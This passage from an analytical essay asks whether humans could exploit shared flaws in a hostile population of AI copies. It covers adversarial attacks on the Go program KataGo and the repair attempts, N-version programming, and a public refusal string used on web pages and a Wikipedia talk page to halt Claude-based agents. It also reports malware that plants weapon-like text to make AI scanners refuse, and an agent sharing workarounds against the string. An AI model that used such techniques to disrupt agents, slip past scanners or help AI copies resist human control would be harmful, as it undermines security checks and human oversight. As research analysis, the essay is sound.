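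Which side is right therefore depends on the kind of attack. In 2007, after the US Air Force decided to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers, the computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider held a workshop of experts to advise it. The resulting report, Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, distinguishes three kinds of attack. Uniformity helps against attacks on badly configured machines, because experts can get one configuration right, but it makes attacks on errors in the software itself more dangerous. Diversity makes it easier to exploit trust between machines, because the attacker can start with the weakest one.

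Geer had returned to the subject two years before the workshop, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* (2005), and had argued that an organisation can either embrace uniformity because it is easier to manage or avoid it in order to survive. The article calculates how little it takes to bring down a uniform firm if any infection that gets in spreads to every machine. For a firm with $y$ machines, the chance of disaster reaches 50% when each machine's own risk is

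$$x = 1 - 0.5^{1/y}.$$

$x$ is about 1 in 7,200 for 5,000 machines and about 1 in 144,000 for 100,000. Humans attacking a large population of AI copies would have the same advantage, but only if their attack spread by itself. A success rate of 1 in 144,000 would be useless if they had to deliver the attack to each copy themselves.

As a compromise, the Air Force workshop recommended that the service keep its uniform software but let each machine automatically rearrange details such as where a program's parts sit in memory. Attacks like Slammer's depend on those details, so an attack written for one machine would probably fail on the next. Microsoft announced a defence of this kind for Windows Vista in 2006, and Geer called the move "total vindication". *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) defended the combination of uniform software and automatic variation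 as sensible.

When this defence works, it usually turns a takeover into a crash. A bank would gladly accept that, because a crashed machine is better than one a thief controls. But if hostile AI copies varied themselves in this way, a crash might still give the humans fighting them much of what they wanted.

### Whether separate development gives separate failures

The 1% chance of losing both systems depends on the assumption that they fail independently. Engineers made the same assumption about N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the final system takes a majority vote of the results. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two particular versions should both fail on only one in a million.

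John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in 1984 and published a full account, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, in 1986. In their experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students all worked from one specification, which the researchers had revised to remove ambiguities found in an earlier experiment, and they were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not remove the same errors from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

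The programs were very reliable on their own. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. With $p_i$ as the failure rate of program $i$, independence predicts that two or more programs will fail on the same input with probability

$$1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i}(1-p_j).$$

The two subtracted terms are the chances that no program fails and that exactly one does. For a million inputs, this gives about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), but the actual number was 1,255. On some inputs, eight programs failed together. The students also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest, which suggests they made similar mistakes because they found the same things difficult. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms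 of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs from the original specification, 23 in each of three programming languages. Shape of Code compares the two sets of results:

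| Programs | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed together less often than the students' programs, but in two of the languages joint failures were about 70 times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently, compared with about 10 times for the students. The number of joint failures was almost equal across the three languages, which suggests that largely the same inputs caused trouble in each. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus still found that combining several versions worked better on average than using a single program.

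A hostile AI population that replaced some of its copies with a separately developed model would likewise gain some protection, but probably less than if the two models failed independently. Both experiments also used random inputs, whereas an attacker can choose them. The students' programs failed together on only about one input in 800, which would be tolerable in ordinary use, but an attacker who found just one of those inputs could use it every time.

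## How humans learned to beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program against a copy of KataGo and found a way to beat it in about 97% of games (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). One of the researchers then learned the method and beat several strong Go programs without a computer's help. Because KataGo is a neural network, its flaw is a closer example of the weaknesses AI copies might share than a bug in ordinary software would be.

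### The game and the program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player who fills a group's last liberty removes the whole group from the board. Dean (2026) points out in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the rules are deterministic and the only reward is a win or a loss at the end. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

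KataGo is a later and stronger program that David Wu published in 2019 and that anyone can download. Given a position, its network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. The program then searches by trying out continuations and using the network to rate the resulting positions. It learned mainly by playing more than 50 million games against itself. Without search, it plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and Wang and colleagues estimate that with 128 search steps per move it is better than any human.

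A match in July 2026 gives an idea of the gap between top human players and KataGo. Shin Jin-seo, the world's leading player, started each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move. Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points after nearly five hours, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won the series two games to one, according to 台灣大紀元's *圍棋第一人 申真諝2：1擊退AI* (2026).

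### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues could enter any position into KataGo's network and read the move probabilities, as anyone running a copy of the program can, but they did not use its weights directly. Those weights stayed fixed, so KataGo did not learn from its losses.

The attacking program started with random weights and learned only from its own turns, because the researchers wanted it to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It predicted its opponent's replies by querying the copy of KataGo, whereas an ordinary Go program works out what it would play itself in the opponent's position. A beginner would almost never beat a superhuman player and would learn little from the games, so the researchers started the program against early, weak versions of KataGo. They moved it on to a stronger version each time it was winning often enough, and later gave KataGo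 more and more search.

The method first produced a trick that had little to do with normal play. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacking program got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used for computers. The researchers added a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacking program then lost every game. They trained a new attacker against the patched version. In the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, one of the researchers recalls that the team considered cancelling this run because it was making no progress, and let it continue only because some of their processors were idle. A few days later, the new attacker began to win. A long run of failed attacks is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem that a system has no flaw.

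Having a copy of KataGo let the attacking program lose many times in private, over about a million practice games, and predict KataGo's replies accurately. Without a copy, the researchers would have had to build an imitation of KataGo from games they had watched. They expected this to take more than the tens of millions of examples that other researchers had needed for simpler tasks. Humans who had kept a copy of a hostile model would have both advantages.

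An outdated copy would be less useful. Attacks that worked on a very early version of KataGo did poorly against later ones. The final attack did poorly against that early version, but it did well against one from about a quarter of the way through training. If hostile copies had retrained themselves since humans last had access, attacks developed on the outdated copy might fail.

### The cyclic attack

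The attack that beat the patched KataGo works by capturing a ring of its stones. The attacker builds a small group in an area where KataGo is strong, and KataGo surrounds it with a connected ring. The attacker then places stones loosely around the outside of the ring and begins to fill its liberties. A competent human would connect the ring to safety or capture some of the stones around it. KataGo tends to play elsewhere until it is too late, and the attacker captures the whole ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

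Wang and colleagues go through one such game in detail. The attacking program opened badly, and by move 10 KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was over 90%. At move 20 the attacking program began a square of four stones that most players would have considered dead. At move 74 it began using those stones in an encirclement that took more than a hundred moves to complete. KataGo could have saved its ring of stones at any point before move 189 and won by a huge margin. A player with only a few months' experience might have found the right move. After move 189 the ring could not be saved, although the game went on for another 109 moves.

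In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

Wu suggested a reason in a comment on the explainer *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network processes the board in layers, and each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. One way to count a group's liberties under this restriction is for each stone to pass a running total to the next. This works for a line or a branching shape, but in a ring the totals can keep going round, so the same liberties are counted repeatedly and the group looks much safer than it is. Wu estimated that large rings matter in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so training would have done little to teach the network a better method.

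Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. There is also good evidence that the ring itself causes the error, since breaking it while leaving the position otherwise much the same often makes the misjudgement disappear. But the network's design may matter less than the rarity of rings in its training. The project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that a Go program the researchers later built on a vision transformer was still vulnerable, even though this type of network lets distant parts of the board exchange information directly.

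### How often the attack works

Wang and colleagues tested the finished attacking program against the strongest KataGo network available when they ran their main experiments:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Attacking program's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacking program used only 600 search steps a move. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6%, won 94% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 steps a move.

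In effect, a separate copy of KataGo played each game in the table. KataGo chooses its moves partly at random, so the games differed, but at 4,096 steps 973 of the 1,000 copies still lost, as one would expect if the flaw were in the weights.

Longer search helps. In a set of ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move, searching for half a million steps found a winning move in eight of them. But the attacking program adapted during training by setting traps that took more moves to close, and in five positions from other games KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion steps. Ten million steps take over an hour per move on an expensive home computer. The result for ten million steps also comes from only 50 games, so the true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

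The attacking program is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a Go novice on the research team, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. When the researchers let the public play against it online, it had a beginner's ranking after more than 2,300 games. Yet it beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals. An opponent of hostile AI copies might likewise not need to match their general ability if it had learned to exploit the right weakness.

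### A human learns the attack

Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team, is a strong amateur, roughly comparable to an international master in chess. He studied the attacking program's games until he could carry out the attack himself. He then played the strongest program available on the Go server KGS, a version of KataGo that the team had not set up, and won 14 of 15 games. According to *Human games*, the team's page of game records, he also captured the ring in the fifteenth game, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. With so few games, his true success rate could be as low as about 70%, which would still be extraordinary for a human.

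Pelrine then gave the same program head starts of three, five and finally nine stones, and still won. A professional who received nine stones would beat virtually any opponent, human or machine. Shin needed a two-stone head start to have a chance against KataGo by normal play.

He also beat a newer KataGo network running 100,000 search steps a move. The attacking program had not trained against this network, so the attack still worked after an update that was not designed to stop it.

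This matters for condition 2, because humans fighting AI copies would probably need computers to find a flaw but might not need them to use it. A method that people can describe in words is also easy to pass on. Pelrine told the *Financial Times*, in remarks that Slashdot reproduced, that an intermediate player could use the method. But according to the explainer, its readers probably can't, though one with solid basic skills should be able to.

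凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that he could now beat the best programs by playing like an idiot. He was sure he would have won in 2017 if he had known this. Nobody can check that, but several programs trained in a similar way to AlphaGo's successors do have the flaw this exploits.

### Other Go programs

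The attacking program did much worse against programs it had not trained against. It used the cyclic attack to win 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), both of which are superhuman at the settings the researchers used. A person who beat the world number one even 3.5% of the time would rank among the top 250 human players, but the attacking program loses to novices.

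Humans have had more success with the attack. Pelrine used it to beat Leela Zero at 100,000 search steps a move and to win six of nine games at 4,096. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that other players have used it to beat the programs Sai and Fine Art.

The difference seems to lie in how the attacker plays, not in whether the other programs have the flaw. Wu tried Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, on test positions and found they all badly misjudged rings. But programs with the same flaw can prefer different moves when several look equally good. The attacking program kept predicting KataGo's replies even when it faced another opponent. An experienced Go player who watched its games says, in the comments on the article by Gleave and colleagues, that it had memorised KataGo's habits and left openings that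 KataGo would not take. Another program might take one by chance and save its ring, even though it still rated the ring as safe. Human attackers mostly close such openings once they are ahead.

A flaw can thus be present in many more programs than any one attack on it can beat. If a hostile AI population ran on several related models, humans might gain more from working out why an attack succeeds than from refining it against the one model they have. These Go programs all learned by a similar method, so it is unclear how closely related models must be to share a flaw.

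### From Go to other AI systems

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be hard to exploit. It had trained against an opponent that was always trying to win, and its search lets it check the moves its neural network first suggests. People had also used it for years, and as far as the researchers know, no one had exploited this flaw. Its losses to a novice-level program show that a very strong system can still have crude weaknesses.

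Some readers doubted that the result means much outside Go. One called it a curiosity about a particular type of network that more training would almost certainly remove. Another replied that even if this flaw disappeared, few people have any reason to look for the next one, so a lack of further discoveries would be weak evidence that no other flaws exist. Retraining results so far favor the second view, since *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new cyclic attacks still beat the retrained KataGo. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

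The Go result may not carry over to a conflict with AI copies, mainly because the conditions of play would differ. The attacking program could lose a million games without consequence. Humans could practise as freely on an AI copy in a laboratory, but this would help only if the laboratory resembled the world outside. KataGo's network receives little besides the board position and the rules, so practice games closely resembled real ones. The instructions, memories and messages that an AI agent receives would be much harder to reproduce. The attacker also gets a clear result to learn from after every game of Go, but might not get one after trying to mislead an AI agent.

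The rules of Go also meet condition 3 for the attacker. KataGo has to answer every move and cannot quit when its opponent behaves strangely. AI copies, by contrast, could refuse to read a suspicious message or stop dealing with whoever sent it.

KataGo keeps no memory of earlier games, which is why Pelrine could beat the same program repeatedly with the same idea. AI copies could record a defeat and warn the others, but a copy would first have to notice that something was wrong. KataGo's estimates showed no danger until its ring was lost, so it would have had no reason to call for help even if it had been able to. A flaw that misleads copies without their noticing could therefore remain exploitable for longer than one that makes them crash, because a copy would have to see the result and work out the cause before it could warn the others.

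The computing power needed for the search could be a further obstacle. If finding a flaw in Karnofsky's first human-level system took 14% of its training computation, as it did for Go, humans would need enough computing power to run more than 40 million copies for a year. The proportion may differ for other systems, but humans who had already lost control of many data centres might struggle to find even a small fraction of that computing power. They would have a much better chance if they had searched before the conflict began.

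## Attempts to repair the Go programs

Since the first attacks on KataGo in 2022, its developer and several groups of researchers have tried to remove the weaknesses that let a novice-level program beat it. Their repairs block attacks the program has already faced. But every time researchers trained a new attacker against a repaired version, the attacker won, usually by capturing a ring of stones again. AI copies under attack would face the same task as KataGo's developer, so these attempts are evidence about condition 4, that an attack works before a patch arrives.

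### The rule about passing

The first repair stopped the passing trick, which Wang and colleagues report had won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The repair was a rule added to the software around KataGo's network, and it left the network's weights unchanged. It forbade KataGo to pass while it still had a legal move outside its own secure territory. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly, since the patched version won about 46% of its games against the unpatched one.

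The cyclic attack, which the researchers found next, took about 2,200 GPU-days of training, compared with about 20 for the pass attack. A GPU-day is one day of computing on one Nvidia V100 chip. The comparison exaggerates what the rule achieved, because the pass attack worked only when KataGo searched very little, whereas the cyclic attack works against deep search.

The rule did not create the second flaw either. At 4,096 search steps a move, the cyclic attacker wins slightly more often against the unpatched KataGo (97.3%) than against the patched one (95.7%). A population that repairs one flaw still has all its others, and the repair gives little indication of how many there are.

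### Training on attack positions

In December 2022 Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's practice games to start from handwritten positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. Online players found more such positions, and as Wu added them the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 KataGo beat the original attacker in 94% of games without search, and in all 50 test games with 32 search steps a move. Wang and colleagues then retrained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days. The retrained attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps a move, and 7 of 40 at 100,000.

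Tom Tseng and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, continued this work in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* They targeted KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024. The original attacker's win rate had fallen to 0%, but retraining it with a slightly different method brought the rate back up to 92%. The retraining took 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence.

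The 8% figure understates how much compute the attack took relative to the defence. It appears to include all of KataGo's training from December 2022 to May 2024 as defence, about 18,400 GPU-days, although more than 99% of the games in that period were ordinary practice. The attack positions probably account for less than 100 GPU-days, while retraining the attacker took about 1,450. Blocking a known attack therefore took much less compute than finding a new one.

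Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings. In it, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to take one back. A rule of Go against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps a move, well above the 64 steps at which that network outplays any human, but it did much worse against deeper search. Training the attacker took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo. Wu found that older networks also misjudged the gift positions, so this flaw too existed before anyone looked for it.

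In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 steps, and the cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 steps had fallen from 65% to 3%. The cyclic attack lost its effect faster than the original one had after the first patch. But Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker from May 2023 for another 293 GPU-days, and it beat the new network in 56% of games at 65,536 steps. This attacker formed a larger, more oblong ring.

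### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's positions could cover only attacks that someone had already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated both attack and defense, starting with the KataGo network from June 2022 and the original cyclic attacker. In each of nine rounds, they first trained the defender, which played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. When the defender stopped improving, they retrained the attacker against it.

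The defender soon won more than 95% of games against each attacker at 256 search steps, although it rarely reached 100% even against an opponent that plays Go badly. Training the defender took 282 GPU-days over the nine rounds, while training the attackers took 5,114, or 18 times as much. If AI copies repaired themselves this way, most of their effort would go into finding their own flaws.

The ninth attacker, which no defender had trained against, won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 steps and 42% at 65,536. Training it took 26% of the computing power used to train the defender, counting the original attacker's training.

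An outsider's attack is a fairer test, because real attackers would not have taken part in the repairs. The researchers trained a new attacker from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and never let it play the first eight defenders. It still learned to win by capturing rings of the defender's stones. It leaves many of its own stones open to capture. The defender could save its ring by taking one of them, but it connects two parts of the ring instead and loses the whole ring. This attacker won 81% of games at 512 steps after training with less than 5% of the defender's computing power.

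The defender's total here includes KataGo's original training and all the earlier attackers. The gap is smaller if only the nine rounds are counted. The fresh attacker took 1,400 GPU-days to train, about a third of the 4,400 that the researchers had spent on training the defender and the eight attackers it learned from.

The nine attackers differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones they placed inside it. A person would see these as variations on one trick, and anyone who knew how to beat one attacker could almost certainly beat them all. The defender learned each variation without learning the general idea. Human experts can carry out several of the new attacks by hand, so people can still exploit the flaw despite the repairs.

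Defenders did well against every earlier attacker, and the final attacker could beat every earlier defender. AI copies that missed the latest patch would therefore be vulnerable to the newest attacks as well as the old ones.

The repairs also weakened the program. At 4,096 steps the final defender lost 66% of its games to the unrepaired KataGo, although it was still far better than any human. AI copies that repaired themselves during a conflict might similarly become less capable.

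### Changing the architecture

KataGo and the other Go programs known to have the flaw apparently all used convolutional networks, the neighbour-to-neighbour design that Wu suspected of causing it. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training the vision-transformer program mentioned earlier. It learned only by playing itself, so it could not have inherited the flaw from KataGo's weights or games. It won two of three games against professionals, and the researchers estimate that it is superhuman at 65,536 search steps per move.

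The original attacker, which had never played against the transformer program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 steps. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 steps. That was a lot of extra training, given that the transformer program itself took 563 GPU-days to train. But the new attack also beat a convolutional program trained for comparison, so it did not depend on a peculiarity of transformers.

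Tseng and colleagues think it unlikely that the transformer was vulnerable because its 16 layers were too few to process a large ring. The attack also worked on a 13 by 13 board, and the program misjudged a ring they built by hand on an 11 by 11 board. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

Some evidence suggests that a network's architecture affects its vulnerability to the cyclic attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a convolutional network with a hybrid that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. Both learned from the same million games between strong human players. Each network then played the original cyclic attacker 30 times from each of 24 positions in which a ring had already formed. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against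 the hybrid. However, nobody retrained the attacker against the hybrid, and the KataGo results show how much testing with a fixed attacker can understate a weakness.

The transformer program shares no weights with KataGo but has the same flaw. Hostile AI copies that built a successor with a different design would therefore have little assurance of escaping their own flaw if they trained the successor in the same way.

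### Playing only against oneself

Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolution as the cause and now suspect self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. Its only opponent has exactly its own strength and way of reasoning. If the program never tries to trap a ring, it never loses by misjudging one, so further training may not correct the mistake. In the transformer program, the weakness appeared early in training and grew as the program got stronger.

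The experiment by Ju and colleagues complicates this explanation. Their convolutional network learned from human games and never played itself, yet it also usually lost its rings. Rings are probably rare in human games too, so the problem may be that the training games contained too few of them. Self-play would then be one cause of this shortage.

Wu gives a similar explanation in an interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. He says nobody is entirely sure of the cause, but points to rules of thumb that fail on rings. An eye is an empty point surrounded by a group, and a group with two real eyes is safe from capture. Players usually count an eye as false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a ring, two eyes that look false by this test can still keep the group alive. People find this confusing at first but learn it from a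 few examples, whereas a network seems to need a great many.

Either explanation is a problem for copies that look for flaws by testing one another, because a copy that overlooks a weakness in itself may not attack it in another. KataGo did not learn to handle rings in millions of games against itself, but a program trained only to beat it found this weakness. Copies could train such attackers, as the researchers did, but the nine rounds show that many weaknesses might remain.

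Tseng and colleagues suggest two other defences that they did not test. A program could train against a varied population of opponents, or it could keep learning while an attacker is learning to beat it. The second would suit AI copies, which need not stay fixed as KataGo did in these experiments. But ordinary updates gave KataGo little protection. The attack on the December 2023 network also beat the other KataGo networks of the same design, going back to March 2023, and failed only after Wu trained KataGo on positions from it.

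### How much harder the attacks became

The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary of the work, says that finding the new attacks took more training than attacking an undefended KataGo. The results collected by Tseng and colleagues show a less steady improvement:

| KataGo version | Attacker's training as a share of the defender's | Win rate at 4,096 steps | Win rate at deeper search |
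|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before any training on rings | 10% | 97% | 72% at 10 million steps |
| May 2023 | 13% | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds, final attacker | 26% | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds, fresh attacker | 5% | 4% | no wins at 8,192 |

Tseng and colleagues put the original attack at 10% of KataGo's own training, rather than the 14% given in the earlier paper, because they use a higher estimate of that training.

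The sharp drop in the fresh attacker's win rate between 512 and 4,096 steps is the best result for the defence. This attacker had stopped improving by the end of training, as had a second new attacker, which won 91% of games at 512 steps but only 5% at 4,096. Both might still have improved with more training, since the original cyclic attacker succeeded only after a long period without progress.

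Between May 2023 and May 2024, the attackers' results improved even though KataGo was training on more and more ring positions. The attackers were also building on past work, since the later ones started from earlier successful ones.

Deep search resembles letting an AI copy think longer before it acts. Raising the search from 4,096 to 65,536 steps per move takes about 16 times as much computation. If the copies in Karnofsky's scenario needed a similar increase to resist an attack, hardware that could run 300 million of them could run only about 19 million at the same speed. The copies would also have to think this long about every input that might be an attack, since KataGo usually does not detect the danger until its ring is lost.

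### KataGo since 2024

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But Wu still considers the research problem unsolved, because there are so many possible fights between groups that some will always be missing from the training data.

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks that same month, but the researchers left them out because their software would have needed more work to run them. In mid-2026 KataGo adopted a transformer design. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis that uses the transformer networks, says in *Transformers are here* that they misread complicated fights less often, but its claim is about ordinary games. Nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks against an attacker trained to beat them.

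## The test string that halted Claude

Until the spring of 2026, a certain line of text could stop Anthropic's AI model, Claude, when it appeared in something the model was reading. Anthropic had published the line so that developers could test their software. From January, people put it on web pages to stop AI agents, and by May Anthropic had disabled it. Unlike the attack on KataGo, it took no skill to use, and it worked on copies run by people with no connection to one another. But the weakness was in the service around the model, not in its weights, so copies running outside that service might not have had it.

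### A test for refusals

Anthropic runs separate programs called classifiers alongside Claude to check text for content that breaks the company's rules. Since the Claude 4 models, a classifier can cut off an answer while Claude is still producing it. The developer's software then receives a partial answer and a code that means "refusal", but no message to show the user. Developers need to test that their software handles this, but they would rather not write forbidden requests. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a documentation page online by September 2025, gave them a fixed string to send instead. Antivirus companies have long offered something similar, a harmless file called EICAR that their programs flag on purpose.

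According to the page, refusals would continue until the software removed the message that had caused them. Chat software usually resends the whole conversation to the model with each new message, so once the string was in a conversation, every later request contained it. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, points out that an attacker could use this to block a conversation until an operator stepped in. The attacker only had to get the string into something Claude would read, such as a support ticket, a log file or a shared chat. The string could also reveal that a product ran on Claude, which would help an attacker choose what to try next.

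### Use on web pages

On 20 January 2026, Lizzie Moratti, posting as morattisec, reported that Claude stopped even when a user linked to Anthropic's documentation page and asked what the string was. Moratti suggested that someone might put the string in a malicious program to prevent Claude from analysing it.

By 28 January Aphyr had added the string to every page of their blog, hoping to reduce spam from language models. When Aphyr then asked Claude about one of the pages, the chatbot paused the conversation and displayed a notice that safety filters had flagged it.

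Aphyr expected the string to take a few days to have its full effect, because Claude often read a stored copy of a page, shared with other users, instead of fetching the current one. Claude also seemed to ignore the string in ordinary paragraphs and page headers, and stopped only when the page marked it as code. These were one person's tests, but they show that text placed on a page may not reach the model in a form that works.

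A reader of the blog guessed that Anthropic would notice the string and remove it from its documentation within about two days, but the string was still stopping Claude in early March. In the blog post *of agents and refusals*, cerement (2026) noted on 13 February that the string had recently been "making the rounds" but that nobody seemed to have found an equivalent for other companies' models.

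### The agent on Wikipedia

In the first week of March, an account called TomWikiAssist began writing Wikipedia articles, mostly about AI. Volunteer editors recognised the style of a language model and questioned the account, which replied that it was an AI agent built on Claude. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, one editor then posted the test string on the account's talk page, where users leave each other messages, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor blocked the account for running without approval.

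The agent, which blogs as clawtom, described the attack in *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), dated 9 March. The agent ran on a schedule and fetched its talk page each time, so each new session stopped at the same point. Finding the cause took twelve hours, because a session that hit the string just ended, as it might have after a timeout or a bug. The logs did show violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested that the agent was doing something wrong. Removing the agent's Wikipedia task did not help, probably because the string was already in its stored conversation. The agent's human operator eventually changed the software to replace the string before it reached the model, and cleared the stored conversation.

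A few days later an editor tried the string again, but it had no effect. In *The Interrogation*, posted on 12 March, clawtom (2026) calls the string a known technique that no longer affected the agent's responses. The agent also complained on its talk page that the editor had interfered with its ability to take part in the discussion. The editor looked through the agent's public code and found that the operator had changed it between the two attempts.

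Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that the agent then posted ways around the string on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Another agent there described its own defence of fetching web pages in a separate process, so that a halt would not stop the process doing the reasoning. Copies in a conflict with humans could presumably share defences in the same way.

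The agent's attempt to protect others went less smoothly. On 13 March it submitted *fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook* (clawtom, 2026), a filter for NanoClaw, the software it ran on. A reviewer found that the filter had no effect. It removed the string from each web page but returned the cleaned text under the wrong labels, so the software ignored it and passed the original page to the model. The agent submitted a correction the next day. If copies under attack all installed a faulty repair like this one, they might believe they were safe while remaining just as vulnerable.

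Some software already filtered the string. A coding session posted on Traces examines the code of Clawdbot, an AI assistant later renamed OpenClaw, which altered the string in a user's message before sending it to Anthropic. According to a comment in the code, this was to keep the string from "poisoning session transcripts". The filter covered only the user's current message, so it might have missed the string on a web page the assistant fetched. A few lines of code outside the model therefore made some of its users less exposed than others.

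### The weights and the service around them

Anthropic distinguishes refusals by classifiers, which arrive as a special code, from refusals that Claude writes as ordinary text. The test string produced the special code, so Frichette describes the problem as "not a vulnerability in Claude itself" but a risk for software that feeds Claude text from strangers.

A flaw in a model's weights is present wherever the model runs, so a copy of KataGo misjudges rings on any computer. The response to the test string, by contrast, depended on software that Anthropic had chosen to run around the model. If misaligned copies moved to servers of their own, as Karnofsky imagined, they could leave that software behind. Running on another company's computers would not necessarily remove it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, in the version online on 23 November 2026, lists cloud services from Amazon, Google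 and Microsoft among the places where classifier refusals apply.

Where a flaw is also determines how humans could look for it. Laboratory tests on a copy of the weights would reveal nothing about a filter that the hostile copies had added later, and humans might waste effort looking for weaknesses in a filter that the copies had discarded.

A developer could put a stop signal in the weights by training a model to halt when it reads a secret phrase. Escaped copies would carry this weakness with them, but they would have a strong reason to look for it and train it away. The phrase would also have to stay secret until humans needed it. Anthropic's string was printed in the instructions, so it wasn't secret, and it worked through the service rather than the weights.

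### One change for every user

The string had stopped working by about the beginning of May. In a Hacker News discussion that was online by 2 May, one user reported that Opus 4.7, a newer Claude model, carried on after reading the string and could even repeat it. Frichette's page dates the patch to May at the latest. By 13 May, the string was gone from Anthropic's documentation page, then titled *Streaming refusals*.

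The exposure window lasted a little over three months from Moratti's post, and the string had been public for at least four months before that. This timeline is a poor measure of how fast Anthropic could have acted, because the string was a deliberate feature and the company may not have seen a change as urgent. The change protected every user of the service at once, including people who had never heard of the problem, whereas the patch against Slammer protected only the machines whose owners had installed it.

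The same Hacker News discussion was mainly about a different trigger. Several users reported that a mention of OpenClaw in a project's history made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, disconnect or require extra payment, apparently because of a billing check. Others tried this and had no problem. The service around a model can evidently gain new weaknesses by accident, even if the model's weights stay the same.

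### Malware that provokes a refusal

In June 2026 researchers found malicious software that exploited language models' refusals without needing a test string. It belonged to Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals passwords and other credentials and spreads through packages of code that programmers download. Many companies ask a language model to check such packages before using them, so one of the malicious files began with a long passage meant for the model. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes the passage as resembling classified documents about weapons. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* reports that the passage was inside a comment, which computers skip when they run a program.

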